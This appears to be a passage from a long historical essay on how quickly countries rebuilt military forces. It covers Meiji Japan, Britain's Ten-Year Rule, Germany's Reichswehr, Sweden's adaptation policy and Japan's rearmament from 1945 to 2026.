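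The new government still had no national army. It tried and failed to combine a central force with troops from the domains, an arrangement the shogunate had also attempted. In 1871 it abolished the domains, which removed its most likely challengers and put all troops under one command. In an interview on the Meiji at 150 Podcast (2019), the historian Colin Jaundrill describes a debate that continued into 1872 between supporters of a small, paid professional army and supporters of conscription. Conscription won largely because it was cheap. The government had taken over the crippling cost of samurai stipends, and conscripts needed only food, housing and uniforms. Conscription would also build up a large reserve.

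The conscription law of 1873 provoked riots in western Japan. Officials later claimed that ignorant peasants had taken the phrase "blood tax" literally, but Jaundrill points out that many rioters drew up clear lists of demands. The law exempted household heads, students, officials and others, and as late as 1879 about 287,000 of the 320,000 men liable for service avoided serving. Officers were scarcer than recruits. Weapons and Warfare, a military history blog, describes an academy that trained former samurai in French methods because Japan did not yet have the schools to prepare anyone else. It estimates that a proper officer's education would have taken a decade even in good conditions.

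The army's hardest domestic test came in 1877, when Saigō Takamori, who had led the emperor's forces in 1868, rebelled in Satsuma. A largely conscript garrison held Kumamoto Castle for about seven weeks until relief arrived, and by September the government had crushed the revolt. The government also had steamships, telegraphs and far more ammunition, and it sent former samurai to fight as police, so its victory does not prove that peasants could beat samurai, as people have often thought. It does show that the state could move and supply a large army inside Japan six years after abolishing the domains.

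### Home-built rifles and a foreign-built fleet

Japan kept hiring foreign instructors. A second French mission trained the army from 1872, a British mission taught naval officers from 1873, and a Prussian major, Jakob Meckel, taught at the staff college from 1885 to 1888. Making weapons at home took longer than learning to use them. In the early 1880s the army introduced the Murata, the first rifle designed in Japan. The Yokosuka shipyard, which the shogunate had founded in 1865 with French engineers, was still getting French help with ship designs in 1889.

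By the end of February 1904, a few weeks into the war with Russia, Japan had six modern battleships and eight armoured cruisers, the next most powerful type. All fourteen were built abroad, the battleships and four of the cruisers in Britain, two cruisers in Italy, and one each in France and Germany. Japanese yards had built some of the smaller cruisers. When Russian mines sank two battleships in May 1904, Japan could not replace them during the war. It won the battle of Tsushima a year later with the ships it had left. By then Japan had been training naval crews for fifty years.

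The table gives a separate rebuild time for each task, counted from the start of serious work on it.

| Task and standard | Began | Achieved | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy about 4,000 modern rifles (Satsuma) | 1866 | 1868 | just over 1 |
| Train rifle units able to defeat the shogunate's army (Chōshū) | 1863 | 1866 | 3 |
| Form a national army able to suppress a major revolt | 1871 | 1877 | 6 |
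| Form a national army able to defeat China | 1871 | 1895 | 24 |
| Design and produce a modern rifle at home | 1855 | early 1880s | 25–30 |
| Build a large armoured warship at home | 1865 | 1907 | 42 |

The starting dates are debatable. If we count from Perry's arrival, Chōshū took thirteen years to pass its first test and the national army took twenty-four. The last two rows also look slow partly because the standard kept rising. The muskets of 1861, for example, would have been respectable twenty years earlier.

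### China's arsenals and the war of 1894–95

Modern weapons alone do not explain why Japan did better than China. China's Qing dynasty began a programme of "self-strengthening" in the 1860s, with large arsenals, foreign engineers and imported machinery. For years Chinese shipyards were ahead of Japan's, according to Elman (2004), in *Naval Warfare and the Refraction of China's Self-Strengthening Reforms*. The Jiangnan Arsenal at Shanghai, founded in 1865, built a 26-gun warship with 1,800 horsepower in 1872. The largest wooden warships from Japan's Yokosuka yard, finished in 1887–88, had 12 guns and 1,622 horsepower. Chinese shipbuilding probably kept a slight lead until 1889.

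The two countries went to war over Korea in 1894. Li Hongzhang, the minister who had built up China's best forces, told the British ambassador that he could crush the Japanese, but China lost every major battle and asked for peace in April 1895. Many people at the time concluded that its industrial programme had failed. Fung (1996), in *Testing the Self-Strengthening*, finds that Chinese soldiers started the war with weapons about as good as those of the Japanese but were much worse shots. In Elman's summary, Fung attributes the defeats on land mainly to better Japanese training and to superior Japanese numbers at the important battles. China's one very well-trained battalion, under Nie Shicheng, fought well early in the war, which supports Fung's emphasis on training.

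At sea the two sides were less evenly equipped. China had impressive tonnage and heavy shells, but by 1894 Japan's fleet was newer and faster, with quicker-firing guns. Elman also judges Japan's officers and sailors better trained. China had lost some of its early lead. The Fuzhou Navy Yard depended on customs revenue, and its yearly allocation fell from 600,000 taels of silver to under 200,000 by 1895.

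China also had several regional fleets, where Japan had one. The China Project's *China's 'southern disaster'* recounts that when the French attacked the Fuzhou fleet in 1884, Li refused to send help from the north and the Guangzhou fleet stayed out of what it regarded as a local dispute. In Japan, rivalry between domains had driven the lords to buy rifles and then brought down the shogunate. The new government could use the lords' weapons and soldiers for national defence only because it abolished the domains in 1871. Rivalry therefore helps to explain how fast Japan rearmed in the 1860s, but it would have been a handicap later.

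The comparison with China also weakens the idea that Japan succeeded because its warriors could read. Tachikawa (立川), in *19世紀初頭の日本の軍事力*, a study of Japanese military strength, estimates that Japan had about 400,000 active samurai in the early nineteenth century, most of whom had become administrators. Such men could study foreign manuals and run a ministry. But China had plenty of educated men too, and the Jiangnan Arsenal had published 98 translations of Western works by 1879. The arsenal's students, however, also practised essays for the civil service examinations, which offered a more prestigious career. Educated samurai already thought of themselves as soldiers, and many needed jobs after 1871. Their military identity and need for work may have mattered more than literacy, though a single comparison between countries of such different size can't settle the question.

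Both countries bought from foreign merchants and hired foreign teachers, so access to them does not explain why Japan won. But that access was still essential, because without it Japan would have had no battleships when it faced Russia in 1904. A country whose enemy could close its ports, or persuade suppliers not to sell, would have had to wait until its own industry could supply it.

Japan also had more time than most threatened countries get. Forty-one years passed between Perry's arrival and the war with China, and no foreign power tried to conquer Japan in that time. The Western powers wanted trade, and the treaties of the 1850s gave them ports, low tariffs and their own courts. They also had wars to fight in the Crimea, India, China and the United States. Japan's case therefore cannot show how a society would rebuild with an invading army already on its territory, or whether Japan could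 have moved faster if necessary.

Foreign powers sometimes kept one another out of Japan. In 1861 a Russian warship anchored at Tsushima, an island between Japan and Korea, and its crew began to build a base. The shogunate asked them to leave but could not force them out. The Russians left after several months, when Britain sent warships.

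## Plans to rebuild on warning: Britain, Germany and Sweden since 1919

Japan had no plan for rearming when Perry arrived in 1853. In the twentieth century, some countries kept small forces in peacetime and planned to enlarge them before a war. Britain chose this approach after 1919 and Sweden chose it after 1996, while the Treaty of Versailles forced it on Germany's officers by capping their army. All three kept professional officers and modern industry throughout, so they started far ahead of Japan.

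### Britain's Ten-Year Rule

In August 1919 the British Cabinet told the armed services to draft their budgets assuming that the empire would fight no great war for ten years and would need no army to send overseas. Arthur Balfour, a former prime minister, objected that nobody could ever rule out war for the next ten years. This assumption, later called the Ten-Year Rule, seems to have had little effect on the services before about 1924.

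In July 1928 the government strengthened the rule by making the ten years start afresh every day. *British War Production*, an official history (Postan 1952), quotes the new assumption that "at any given date there will be no major war for ten years". The Committee of Imperial Defence, which advised the Cabinet, was to review the assumption annually, and any department could ask it to reconsider. In practice, dropping the assumption meant persuading a government that wanted to save money. The Chiefs of Staff succeeded only after Japan had attacked Manchuria and Shanghai, and the government dropped the rule in March 1932.

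The Ten Year Rule was a better forecast than its reputation suggests. Britain went to war in September 1939, so any prediction of ten years of peace made before September 1929 was correct. But the rule set no date by which rebuilding had to begin, and meanwhile governments let the arms factories run down. Between 1918 and 1933, the workforce fell from 65,000 to fewer than 7,000 at the Royal Arsenal in Woolwich, and from about 9,500 to 800 at the small-arms factory in Enfield. Some of this decline was inevitable after a world war, but the private arms industry also shrank below its pre-war size, from at least four major firms in 1913 to one, Vickers-Armstrongs, in 1934.

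The army fared worst, receiving about £2 million a year for weapons and stores, less than nine per cent of a small total. Britain had invented the tank, but in 1936 its army had 375, of which 304 were officially obsolete. Hardly anyone outside Vickers-Armstrongs could design a new one. In 1937 soldiers on manoeuvres used wooden dummies in place of the heavier tanks. Even buying a foreign design took years. The War Office chose a Czech light machine gun, which became the Bren, in 1933, and the army received the first British-made ones at the end of 1937.

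The Air Ministry did more to preserve its suppliers. It shared out its few orders among some sixteen aircraft firms so that each could keep its designers and a core of workers. This maintained an industrial cadre, but orders were so scarce that Westland made stainless steel beer barrels to stay in business. The firms survived, but they had too little work to learn mass production.

Dropping the rule did not start rearmament. The Cabinet decided in autumn 1934 to make good the worst deficiencies within five years, and adopted its first full programme only in early 1936. Until then, air policy aimed largely to impress Germany and reassure voters by putting many aircraft in the front line, with few reserves behind them. Postan also finds a technical reason for waiting. The Spitfire and other modern types were not ready in 1934 and 1935, and the Air Staff did not want to fill its squadrons with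 aircraft that would soon be obsolete.

Financial limits held rearmament back for longer. As late as autumn 1937, ministers insisted that rearmament must not interfere with normal trade, although more than a million and a half people were out of work. The Chancellor of the Exchequer argued in 1938 that sound finances were a weapon, since Britain could beat a strong aggressor only in a long war. According to the Council on Geostrategy, some historians think Treasury rationing kept the programme realistic. Spending on the services still rose steeply, from 2.8 per cent of national income in 1934–35 to 7.7 per cent in 1938–39, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *The fourth arm of defence*.

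In April 1938, after Germany occupied Austria, the Cabinet approved 12,000 aircraft in two years, as many as the industry thought it could build. From then on the main shortage was skilled labour, as Postan recounts in *Early Replacement, 1934-1938*, a chapter of the same history. By September the programme required the aircraft industry to triple its workforce, from about 60,000 to 180,000, in four months. Firms could absorb new workers at no more than eight per cent a month, so tripling would take over fourteen months. To use workers already employed elsewhere, the ministry proposed that aircraft firms pass at least 35 per cent of their outstanding orders to other engineering companies. Monthly deliveries rose from 210 aircraft in March 1938 to 681 in June 1939.

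The British government made no plans for a land war in Europe until spring 1939. A year later the Germans drove the British army out of France, and it left most of its heavy equipment behind. That summer the Royal Air Force, with modern fighters and radar, beat off the German air force. Both services had had the same warning, but the air force had spent about four years on serious rearmament and the army only about one. The army survived its late start only because the sea, the navy and the air force protected it.

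### Germany's army of 100,000

The Treaty of Versailles allowed Germany 100,000 professional soldiers and 15,000 sailors, and banned tanks, heavy artillery, submarines and an air force, according to German History in Documents and Images. It also abolished the military academies and the General Staff, the army's elite planning body. Soldiers had to enlist for twelve years and officers for twenty-five. The Allies wanted these long terms to stop Germany from building up a large reserve by passing men quickly through a small army, as Prussia had done under Napoleon's domination.

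General Hans von Seeckt, who commanded the German army from 1920 to 1926, used it to train leaders. With so few places to fill, he could choose his men carefully. They learned to do jobs one or more ranks above their own, so that a sergeant could take over a platoon and a company could become the core of a regiment. The General Staff continued under the name Troop Office. According to *Transformation of the German Reichsheer*, a thesis on the army of 1919 to 1935, Germany was the only major combatant to study the tactical lessons of the First World War thoroughly and systematically. The thesis treats the resulting doctrine and training as the foundation for the army's later growth.

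Doctrine for tanks and aircraft was of limited use to men who had never handled either, so Germany ran secret schools in the Soviet Union, for pilots at Lipetsk from 1925 and for tank officers near Kazan from 1929. Lipetsk trained roughly 120 fighter pilots before it closed in 1933, and Kazan trained a few dozen officers. These men were too few to fight a war, but the schools gave the future air force and tank units instructors with first-hand experience of the machines.

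The German army began planning its expansion in 1928, five years before Hitler took power. On 3 February 1933, four days after becoming chancellor, he told its leaders that he meant to rebuild the military and wage war, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum. Conscription returned in March 1935. Little more than six years separated the army limited by the Versailles treaty from the heavily armed forces of 1939 (Deist, 1977, *Zum Problem der deutschen Aufrüstung 1933-1936*). When it mobilised that summer, the army had about 3.7 million men, including those in training units at home.

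Growth on this scale diluted the cadre of trained leaders. The treaty had allowed 4,000 officers, and by 1939 the army had more than 20,000 regular officers and many more in reserve. It found them by taking in policemen, promoting sergeants, shortening courses and recalling veterans of the First World War, much as Japan would later turn to former imperial officers. Training men for jobs above their rank had produced excellent leaders, but each now had far more recruits to lead.

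The army also lacked trained reservists of the right age. Men born between about 1901 and 1913 had been too young for the First World War and were too old for the first call-up in 1935. Germans called these age groups the "white years", and the army could give many of them only a few months' training. This shortage was the treaty's most lasting success, because later spending could not make up for the training those men had missed in the 1920s.

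Germany's hasty rearmament left its army with weaknesses. Many tanks broke down on the road to Vienna in March 1938, though they met no resistance. After the conquest of Poland in 1939, the high command judged that much of its infantry had attacked poorly, and it spent the winter retraining them. It had time because Britain and France, still building up their own forces, stayed on the defensive until May 1940.

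Six years is therefore fast for expanding a cadre into a mass army, but Germany had unusual advantages. Its government had decided on war and chose when to begin, so it needed no warning. No other country seriously interfered, even when Hitler sent troops into the demilitarised Rhineland in 1936, while the German army was still weak. A country that rearms because it fears invasion cannot assume that its enemy will wait until it is ready.

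### Sweden's plan to adapt

During the Cold War Sweden was neutral, with a large conscript army and its own arms industry, though it quietly depended on Western technology and expected Western help. After the Soviet Union collapsed, parliament decided that Sweden could reduce its troop numbers and readiness as long as it could restore both in time. Officials called this *anpassning*, or adaptation. FV-nytt (1997), the Swedish air force's magazine, explained to staff that the forces must be able to become fit for war again within one year and to expand over a longer period. By 1999 the government was describing two further steps: growth within five years to match military developments around the Baltic, and preparation over more than ten years to meet a larger attack.

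Parliament's auditors, Riksdagens revisorer (1999), found that detailed planning had concentrated on the one-year step. Parliament had asked repeatedly since 1995 how adaptation would work, but neither the government nor the armed forces had properly explained the longer steps. The armed forces had not clearly stated how long rearmament would take in different cases, although Sweden was relying on being able to rearm in time.

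In their report for 1997, the Swedish armed forces said that even after a year's recovery they could not successfully defend the country against an enemy whose forces had been restored to full strength. Doing so would require a considerably larger organisation than Sweden could mobilise by then. They accepted the shortfall because they thought war unlikely.

The government also had to decide when to start rebuilding, and then ask parliament for extra money. It could draw on emergency credit only in war, when war threatened, or in similarly extraordinary conditions, by which time it would be very late to start. In an exercise at the government offices, financial obstacles helped to delay the decision until it was too late. A senior defence ministry official replied that the exercise had been badly run and proved little. The auditors still wanted the funding rules changed. They also recommended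 an independent institute to assess threats, because the governing party controlled the text of the main cross-party reports on them. As in Britain under the Ten-Year Rule, the politicians who had to declare a warning would also have to fund the rebuilding.

Sweden's defence plans cost more than its budget, even though the auditors calculated that a Swede paid 43 per cent more for defence than a resident of the average NATO country. According to *The Defence Resolutions of 1992 and 1996*, politicians and military headquarters knew by mid-1995 that they were about 10 billion kronor a year short, close to a quarter of the 1999 budget. Parliament nevertheless agreed in 1996 to buy 64 more Gripen fighters and to continue mechanising the army. This probably left less money for the training and spare units that any expansion would depend on.

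Sweden's next round of cuts removed much of what the plan was supposed to restore. *Our Future Defence* (2004), a Swedish policy document, argued that countries could no longer protect themselves in isolation and that new threats, such as regional conflicts, were harder to predict. Sweden closed regiments, withdrew its permanent garrison from the Baltic island of Gotland in 2005 and concentrated on missions abroad. In 2010 it suspended conscription and so began creating its own white years, age groups with little or no military training, although no treaty required it to. *Why Sweden Suspended Military Service* (Lindberg 2019) traces the policy process from 1990 to the suspension.

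Around New Year 2013, Sweden's supreme commander, Sverker Göranson, said publicly that the country could defend one area for about a week. That Easter, Russian bombers flew a mock attack towards Sweden at night. No Swedish fighters took off to meet them, but Danish jets on NATO duty in Lithuania did.

Sweden continued its defence cuts after Russia invaded Georgia in 2008, but Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 led it to stop them. In 2015 it expanded its defence plans and resumed planning for civil defence, which received no substantial money until after 2020. Troops returned to Gotland in 2016 and conscripts to service in 2018, in much smaller numbers than during the Cold War. Sweden gained a formal security guarantee when it joined NATO in 2024, nine years after it began rebuilding.

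The rebuilding has produced usable forces. Sweden leads a NATO battlegroup in Finland and has sent ground troops to Latvia. However, the Swedish Defence Commission (2026), a cross-party body, reports that the starting point was in several respects worse than previously estimated, especially the condition and availability of equipment. NATO wants three heavy brigades and one light brigade from Sweden by 2031. The parties have agreed to borrow up to 300 billion kronor for defence, but the commission says current funding will not fully meet Sweden's NATO targets. If the brigades are ready on time, it will be sixteen years after the 2015 decision.

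### What each country kept and who gave the warning

| | Britain | Germany | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Best preserved** | Navy, aircraft designers | Leaders, staff work, doctrine | Fighter aircraft, arms industry |
| **Main gap** | Army weapons and the factories to make them | Trained reservists, banned weapons | Army units, reservists, civil defence |
| **Who had to act** | Cabinet | A government that wanted war | Government and parliament |
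| **Serious rebuilding began** | 1936 (air), 1939 (army for Europe) | 1933 | 2015 |
| **Was it in time?** | Yes in the air, no on land | Yes, for a war it started | Untested |

In the earlier example of an invented coastal state, leaders took longest to replace, and Germany's experience shows the benefit of keeping them. Britain's experience, though, suggests that what takes longest to rebuild depends on what a country has neglected. In 1938 Britain had plenty of officers but could not train aircraft workers fast enough. A cadre is most useful when it covers every part of the defence effort that takes years to rebuild, including factory work.

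The delay before governments acted did at least as much harm as the slow pace of rebuilding. If we count Hitler's appointment in January 1933 as the first clear sign, Britain had more than seven years before the fighting in France began. It waited three years to start serious rearmament in the air and six to plan for a European land war. Sweden let seven years pass between Russia's 2008 war with Georgia and its own 2015 decision to rebuild. Planners in both countries had enough information, but acting on it meant spending money at once against a danger that might never arrive, and each year of peace seemed to justify waiting.

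In 1996 Sweden took the risk of relying on a plan to rebuild its defences on warning. No enemy has invaded since, but the Swedish Defence Commission now rejects that approach. It wants Sweden to keep sufficient forces of its own even through long periods of calm, because it does not believe a country can satisfactorily restore its defences once a crisis has begun.

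## Japan's disarmament and rearmament, 1945–2026

The Allies left Japan no army after the Second World War, whereas after the First they had allowed Germany 100,000 men, a force its generals used to train leaders. When Japan surrendered in August 1945, it had roughly seven million men under arms, about half of them overseas. The occupation authorities, under the American general Douglas MacArthur, disbanded these forces, closed the military academies and abolished the army and navy ministries before the end of the year. From January 1946 they barred more than 200,000 people from public office, most of them former officers. MacArthur's staff also drafted the constitution of 1947, in which Article 9 renounced war and the keeping of armed forces.

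Arms factories stopped work too, and Japanese firms could not legally make weapons again until spring 1952. But American policy changed in 1950, after only five years, when most of the former officers, engineers and foremen were still of working age.

### The minesweeping crews

The Japanese navy's minesweepers kept working after the surrender. American aircraft had dropped more than 10,000 mines around Japan, and the Japanese navy had laid tens of thousands of its own, which made many harbours unsafe for ships bringing food. The occupation kept about 10,000 Japanese sailors and some 350 vessels to clear the mines, and dozens of the men died doing it. In 1948 the crews became part of a new coast guard, the Maritime Safety Agency.

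In 1950 the United States needed minesweepers for the Korean War from Japan, the country it had disarmed. The US Navy wanted to land troops at Wonsan, a heavily mined port in North Korea, but had given up most of its own minesweepers since 1945. Between October and December 1950, Japan secretly sent 46 vessels and about 1,200 men to Korean waters. One vessel hit a mine off Wonsan, killing a crewman, and several others returned to Japan.

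The minesweepers joined Japan's new navy in 1954, and four of their successors cleared mines in the Persian Gulf in 1991. Japan never lost its minesweeping capacity, so there is no rebuild time to measure, but it had to rebuild its army from nothing.

### 74,158 recruits and no officers

North Korea invaded the South on 25 June 1950, and the United States sent its occupation troops from Japan to fight there. *The Korean War and The National Police Reserve of Japan* (Kuzuhara, 2006) reports that by mid-September "nothing resembling a military force remained in Japan". On 8 July MacArthur had already ordered the prime minister, Yoshida Shigeru, to create a National Police Reserve of 75,000 men and add 8,000 to the coast guard. Neither man had wanted to rearm Japan. Yoshida had cited the constitution, public feeling and the economy as reasons not to, and in June MacArthur had rejected the American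 envoy John Foster Dulles's advice to accept limited rearmament.

The police handled recruitment. They opened applications on 13 August, began testing at 183 locations four days later, and enrolled the first men on 23 August. By 12 October, just over three months after MacArthur's letter, 74,158 men aged 18 to 35 had joined, chosen from more than five applicants for each position.

Every recruit entered at the lowest rank, Patrolman Second Class. The force had no officers, so its headquarters picked temporary ones, who wore armbands. Recruits complained that headquarters favoured men with good English and years of police service. Okamoto Kenshichi, who held the rank of lieutenant, ran the daily business of the whole force under American direction until 23 October.

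The government then found 1,000 officers among civilians. It chose 800 by open competition, with 13 applicants for each place, and gave priority to people who had supervised others in an earlier job. Public offices recommended the other 200. The commander, Hayashi Keizō, was a career civil servant from the Home Ministry.

The recruits had more experience than their ranks suggested. At the end of 1950, 52.5 per cent of the force had a military background, and 5,251 members had been officers. The Japanese original of Kuzuhara's article makes clear that these men had been reserve officers during the war rather than career professionals, although the English version says they became reserve officers. The Police Reserve thus had thousands of men who had probably led small units, but hardly anyone who had commanded a battalion or planned the movements of a division. The men who knew how to do that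 were mainly those the purge excluded.

### The purged officers and the American instructors

MacArthur's staff disagreed about employing the purged officers. Charles Willoughby, his intelligence chief, asked Hattori Takushirō, a former head of operations planning in the Imperial Army, to draw up a list of candidates, and Hattori named about 400. Courtney Whitney, who ran the occupation's political reforms, objected to employing them, and MacArthur decided against it.

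American instructors filled some of the gap. The advisory group began with 405 people, about one for every 180 recruits, and grew to 975 by April 1952. In its fastest course, the group trained 320 men with military experience and good schooling for four weeks at Etajima, then sent the best 40 to Tokyo for six weeks of staff training through interpreters. The graduates became the equivalent of majors, a rank that normally takes ten years or more to reach in an established army, and commanded battalions or served on staffs.

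The advisers dictated the content and method of all training and would not let the Japanese add anything of their own. Most recruits did not mind much, according to a Police Reserve study that Kuzuhara cites, but many former soldiers did. They had joined believing that the force would become a national army, and some resigned in disgust. The force lost 8,500 members in its first year, more than a tenth of its strength.

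China's entry into the Korean War changed MacArthur's mind about weapons. On 3 January 1951 he asked Washington for enough heavy equipment for roughly four American infantry divisions, including 307 medium tanks. The Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed in principle within weeks, but the State Department stalled because Allied policy still required a disarmed Japan. The tanks and howitzers did not get final approval until July 1952.

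The purge ended in stages over the same period. The first career officers to return, in June 1951, were 245 men from an academy class commissioned just before the surrender. Officials picked them because they had spent the least time under the old army's influence. Their short service also left them with little experience, and they did poorly as middle-ranking officers, as the officials had expected.

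Matthew Ridgway, who replaced MacArthur in April 1951, worried most about the Police Reserve's senior ranks. In Korea he had seen units collapse under untrained leaders. He warned Washington in May that for two or three years the force would depend on senior staff without adequate skills, and that American troops would suffer for it if the Soviet Union attacked. Ridgway wanted former colonels brought back at once. Yoshida's government distrusted Hattori's circle and refused, but it accepted 405 former majors and lieutenant colonels in October and 407 junior officers in December. By the end of the year, one officer in five was a former professional. Eleven colonels followed in July 1952.

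American planners estimated that Japanese units could reach a reasonable combat standard with tanks and artillery in nine to eleven months, provided that the force recruited purged officers and the United States supplied most of its vehicles. In October 1952 the National Safety Force, with 110,000 men, replaced the Police Reserve. By the end of that month it had 190 tanks and 228 howitzers.

The returning officers built an army that differed from the old one. In March 1951 Hattori's group listed the old army's faults, among them an obsession with quick victory, too much faith in infantry charges and neglect of supply. Most of these criticisms were consistent with American doctrine, which the new force learned from 64 translated manuals. A new division had twice as many guns as an old one and could fire three times the weight of shells in a minute. Some officers doubted that Japan could ever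 supply ammunition on that scale and argued for a Japanese style of fighting. The dispute lasted until about 1961, when the army's chief of staff, Sugita Ichiji, ruled in favour of the American style. Sugita and the leaders of both camps were among the eleven colonels of 1952, so a very small group of experienced officers had shaped an army of more than 100,000.

The United States kept protecting Japan while it rearmed, which severely limits the conclusions this case can support. It also supplied the weapons, manuals and instructors. In April 1951 it began moving two National Guard divisions to Japan, and they took over the defence of Hokkaido and northern Honshu against a Soviet landing while the Police Reserve trained. American ships and aircraft protected the country throughout. The twenty-seven months from MacArthur's letter to the tanks of October 1952 are therefore how long rebuilding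 took under American protection. If the Americans had left in 1950, Japan would have needed another source of weapons and training, and its recruits would have had only carbines to fight an invader.

### An army or a constabulary?

Historians disagree about what kind of force Japan had created. French (2010), in *A History of Japan's National Police Reserve 1950-1952*, argues that the Police Reserve was a constabulary, an armed force for keeping order at home, modelled on those the Americans had set up in the Philippines and Korea. French complains that many historians have assumed it was an army from the start and have treated it as something the Americans imposed. In this account the Japanese government enthusiastically supported stronger internal security because the Japanese Communist Party had turned to violence. By 1952 rioters were throwing petrol bombs at the police.

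Those who argue that the National Police Reserve was an army from the start can cite the American army's own 1955 history of the force, which states that "the new police unit was actually a military organization". It also describes a "cover plan" to use the word "police" and police ranks to hide the start of a Japanese army from critics in Japan and abroad. Frank Kowalski, chief of staff of the advisory group, later thought that the disguise had stunted the force and that MacArthur should have had the constitution amended.

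The force's weapons and training favour French's view for the first year. Recruits began with carbines, and until October 1951 their exercises concentrated on public order. Specialised branches, such as engineers and signals, began training only after Japan signed a peace treaty in September 1951, and exercises for whole regiments followed in the summer of 1952. Ota (2024), in *The interrelationship between rearmament and security policy in Japan*, finds a similar shift in plans for using the force. At first its officials expected the ordinary police to share in decisions to deploy it. Such deployments became less likely during the second half of 1951, and from 1952 the police prepared their own security units.

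A constabulary can also be an early stage of an army. South Korea's constabulary, which had the same English name as Japan's, became the South Korean army in 1948. American planners probably intended the same for Japan's, whatever its members were doing in 1950. The measure of Japan's recovery therefore depends on whether the Police Reserve is judged as a constabulary or as an army. It could probably have been used against riots by autumn 1951, but even a year later it could not have held out alone against the Soviet Union, which the Joint Chiefs believed had 35 divisions in the Far East.

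### Seven years without aircraft

In July 1954 Japan created the Self-Defense Forces, with separate ground, maritime and air branches. The air branch had the hardest start. Japanese factories had built about 28,000 aircraft in 1944, but in November 1945 the occupation ordered all Japanese aviation to end by the close of the year. The ban covered research and teaching as well as building and flying. Universities closed their aeronautics departments, engineers moved to the car and railway industries, and factories that had made fighters began making motor scooters.

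The ban ended in spring 1952, after seven years. That is a short part of an engineer's career, and Japan's engineers could still design a wing and run a workshop. But they had missed the most important change of those years, other countries' move from propellers to jets. Japan had flown only one jet prototype, in August 1945.

Japanese manufacturers caught up by repairing American aircraft and then by licensed production, which means making another country's weapon at home with its permission and from its designs. From 1956 Mitsubishi assembled F-86 fighters, at first from American parts and then increasingly from its own, and it had finished 300 by 1961. Kawasaki built American jet trainers in the same way. A Japanese-designed jet trainer with a British engine first flew in January 1958.

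Front-line fighters took much longer. Japan built three more American types under licence, and the first supersonic fighter it designed itself, the F-1, entered service only in the late 1970s, about 25 years after the ban ended. The next fighter, the F-2, was a modified American F-16. The United States would not hand over the F-16's flight-control code, so Japanese engineers wrote their own.

Lost skill explains only part of that delay. Licences were also cheaper and quicker than new designs, the Japanese air force was a small customer, and the United States preferred its allies to fly American aircraft. Under licence, Japanese firms learned how to build advanced aircraft but had few chances to decide what to build. Few countries now design a fighter alone, and Japan is developing its next one with Britain and Italy. *Japan shrugs off GCAP delays, fast-tracks export rules for future warplane*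 (Chavez, 2026) describes delays and reports that costs have tripled.

### What Japan left to the United States

A 1951 treaty let the United States keep its bases in Japan, and a new treaty in 1960 committed it to help defend the country. Japanese officials often described the arrangement as a shield and a spear. Japan, the shield, would guard its own territory and nearby waters, while the United States, the spear, would attack enemy bases and deter nuclear attacks. Under guidelines the two governments agreed on in 1978, Japan would repel a limited, small-scale invasion by itself and hold out against anything larger until American help arrived.

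Within those limits, Japan became very good at hunting submarines and clearing mines. By the end of the Cold War it had about a hundred modern anti-submarine patrol aircraft, and its minesweepers were among the best in the world. But it avoided equipment that looked offensive. When it bought F-4 fighters around 1970, it had the bombing computers removed and the air-refuelling equipment disabled. It had no tanker aircraft until 2008, and it relied on American satellites for warning of missile launches.

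In 1956 the government told parliament that Japan could lawfully strike missile bases abroad if it had no other means of defending itself, but for more than sixty years no government bought the weapons to do so. American protection had removed the need, and public opinion made the purchase unattractive. Japan had never had this capacity, so it had none to recover when policy changed.

### Missiles, money and a joint command since 2022

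The government changed its policy in December 2022, when it adopted three new security documents. They committed Japan to acquiring "counterstrike" weapons, which can hit bases in an enemy's country, and to raising defence-related spending to 2 per cent of gross domestic product by fiscal 2027. Russia had invaded Ukraine that February, and China had fired missiles into waters near Japan in August.

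Japanese industry delivered the first of the new long-range missiles. Yamaguchi (2023), in *Japan signs $2.8 billion deals for long-range missile development*, reported contracts that included an improved version of Mitsubishi's Type 12 anti-ship missile. The improved missile, the Type-25, has a range of about 1,000 kilometres, enough to reach parts of the Chinese coast, according to The Straits Times' *Japan deploys long-range missile launcher during major drill with US* (2026). The army deployed it at Kumamoto in March 2026, just under three years after the contracts and about five years after Japan decided, in late 2020, to extend the missile's range. Mitsubishi could work this quickly because it had been making anti-ship missiles for decades. Japan has also deployed a gliding missile in Shizuoka and begun to receive Joint Strike Missiles, a Norwegian design, for its fighters.

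The American Tomahawk cruise missile was supposed to fill the gap until enough Japanese missiles were ready. Japan agreed in January 2024 to buy 400 Tomahawks (Yamaguchi, 2024, *Japan buys hundreds of Tomahawk missiles from United States*). In July 2026 the destroyer *Chōkai* became the first Japanese ship to test-fire one. Japan Today's *Japan destroyer returns to home port, equipped with Tomahawk missile capability* lists seven more destroyers for conversion.

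The ships may be ready before the missiles. According to John (2026), in *America's missile stockpiles will take years to rebuild after Iran*, the US Navy bought an average of 86 Tomahawks a year for a decade and then fired more than 1,000 in the war with Iran. Japan's order equals more than four years of purchases at that rate. China Military Online (2026), the Chinese armed forces' news site, claims in a hostile commentary, *漫评丨掏双份钱换张空头支票*, that Washington has told Japan to expect its missiles at least two years late. The American figures make a long delay plausible. A protector that is also the main supplier can leave its client short of weapons by fighting a war elsewhere, even if the two have not quarrelled.

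Japan has also changed how it commands its forces. Until 2025 the chief of the joint staff had to advise the prime minister and direct operations at the same time, which had proved very difficult after the 2011 earthquake and tsunami. In March 2025, 71 years after creating the Self-Defense Forces, Japan opened a Joint Operations Command in Tokyo, with about 240 staff, to direct all three services. The command also gives the Americans a single headquarters to work with.

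Defence spending reached 2 per cent of GDP in fiscal 2025, two years early (Xinhua, *Japan's ruling LDP calls for defense spending hike*, 2026). The cabinet's draft budget for fiscal 2026 was 9.4 per cent larger than the year before (Yamaguchi, *Japan's Cabinet OKs record defense budget that aims to deter China*, 2025). The government of Takaichi Sanae is now revising the 2022 documents and hopes to finish by 18 December 2026. Brookings, in *Japan's national security*, describes the revision as years ahead of schedule. The government is considering 56.3 trillion yen for the five years from fiscal 2027, up from 43 trillion in the current plan, according to an Asahi Shimbun story (cited in Li, *Japan pushes for substantial increase in defense spending*, 2026).

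The table compares the main tasks before the 2022 decision with their position in early December 2026.

| Task | Before the 2022 decision | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Striking bases abroad | United States | Japan has its first long-range missiles; Tomahawks probably late |
| Directing all three services | Joint staff chief, alongside other duties | Joint Operations Command |
| Finding distant targets | Mainly United States | Still largely United States; Japan is planning more satellites |
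| Nuclear deterrence | United States | United States |

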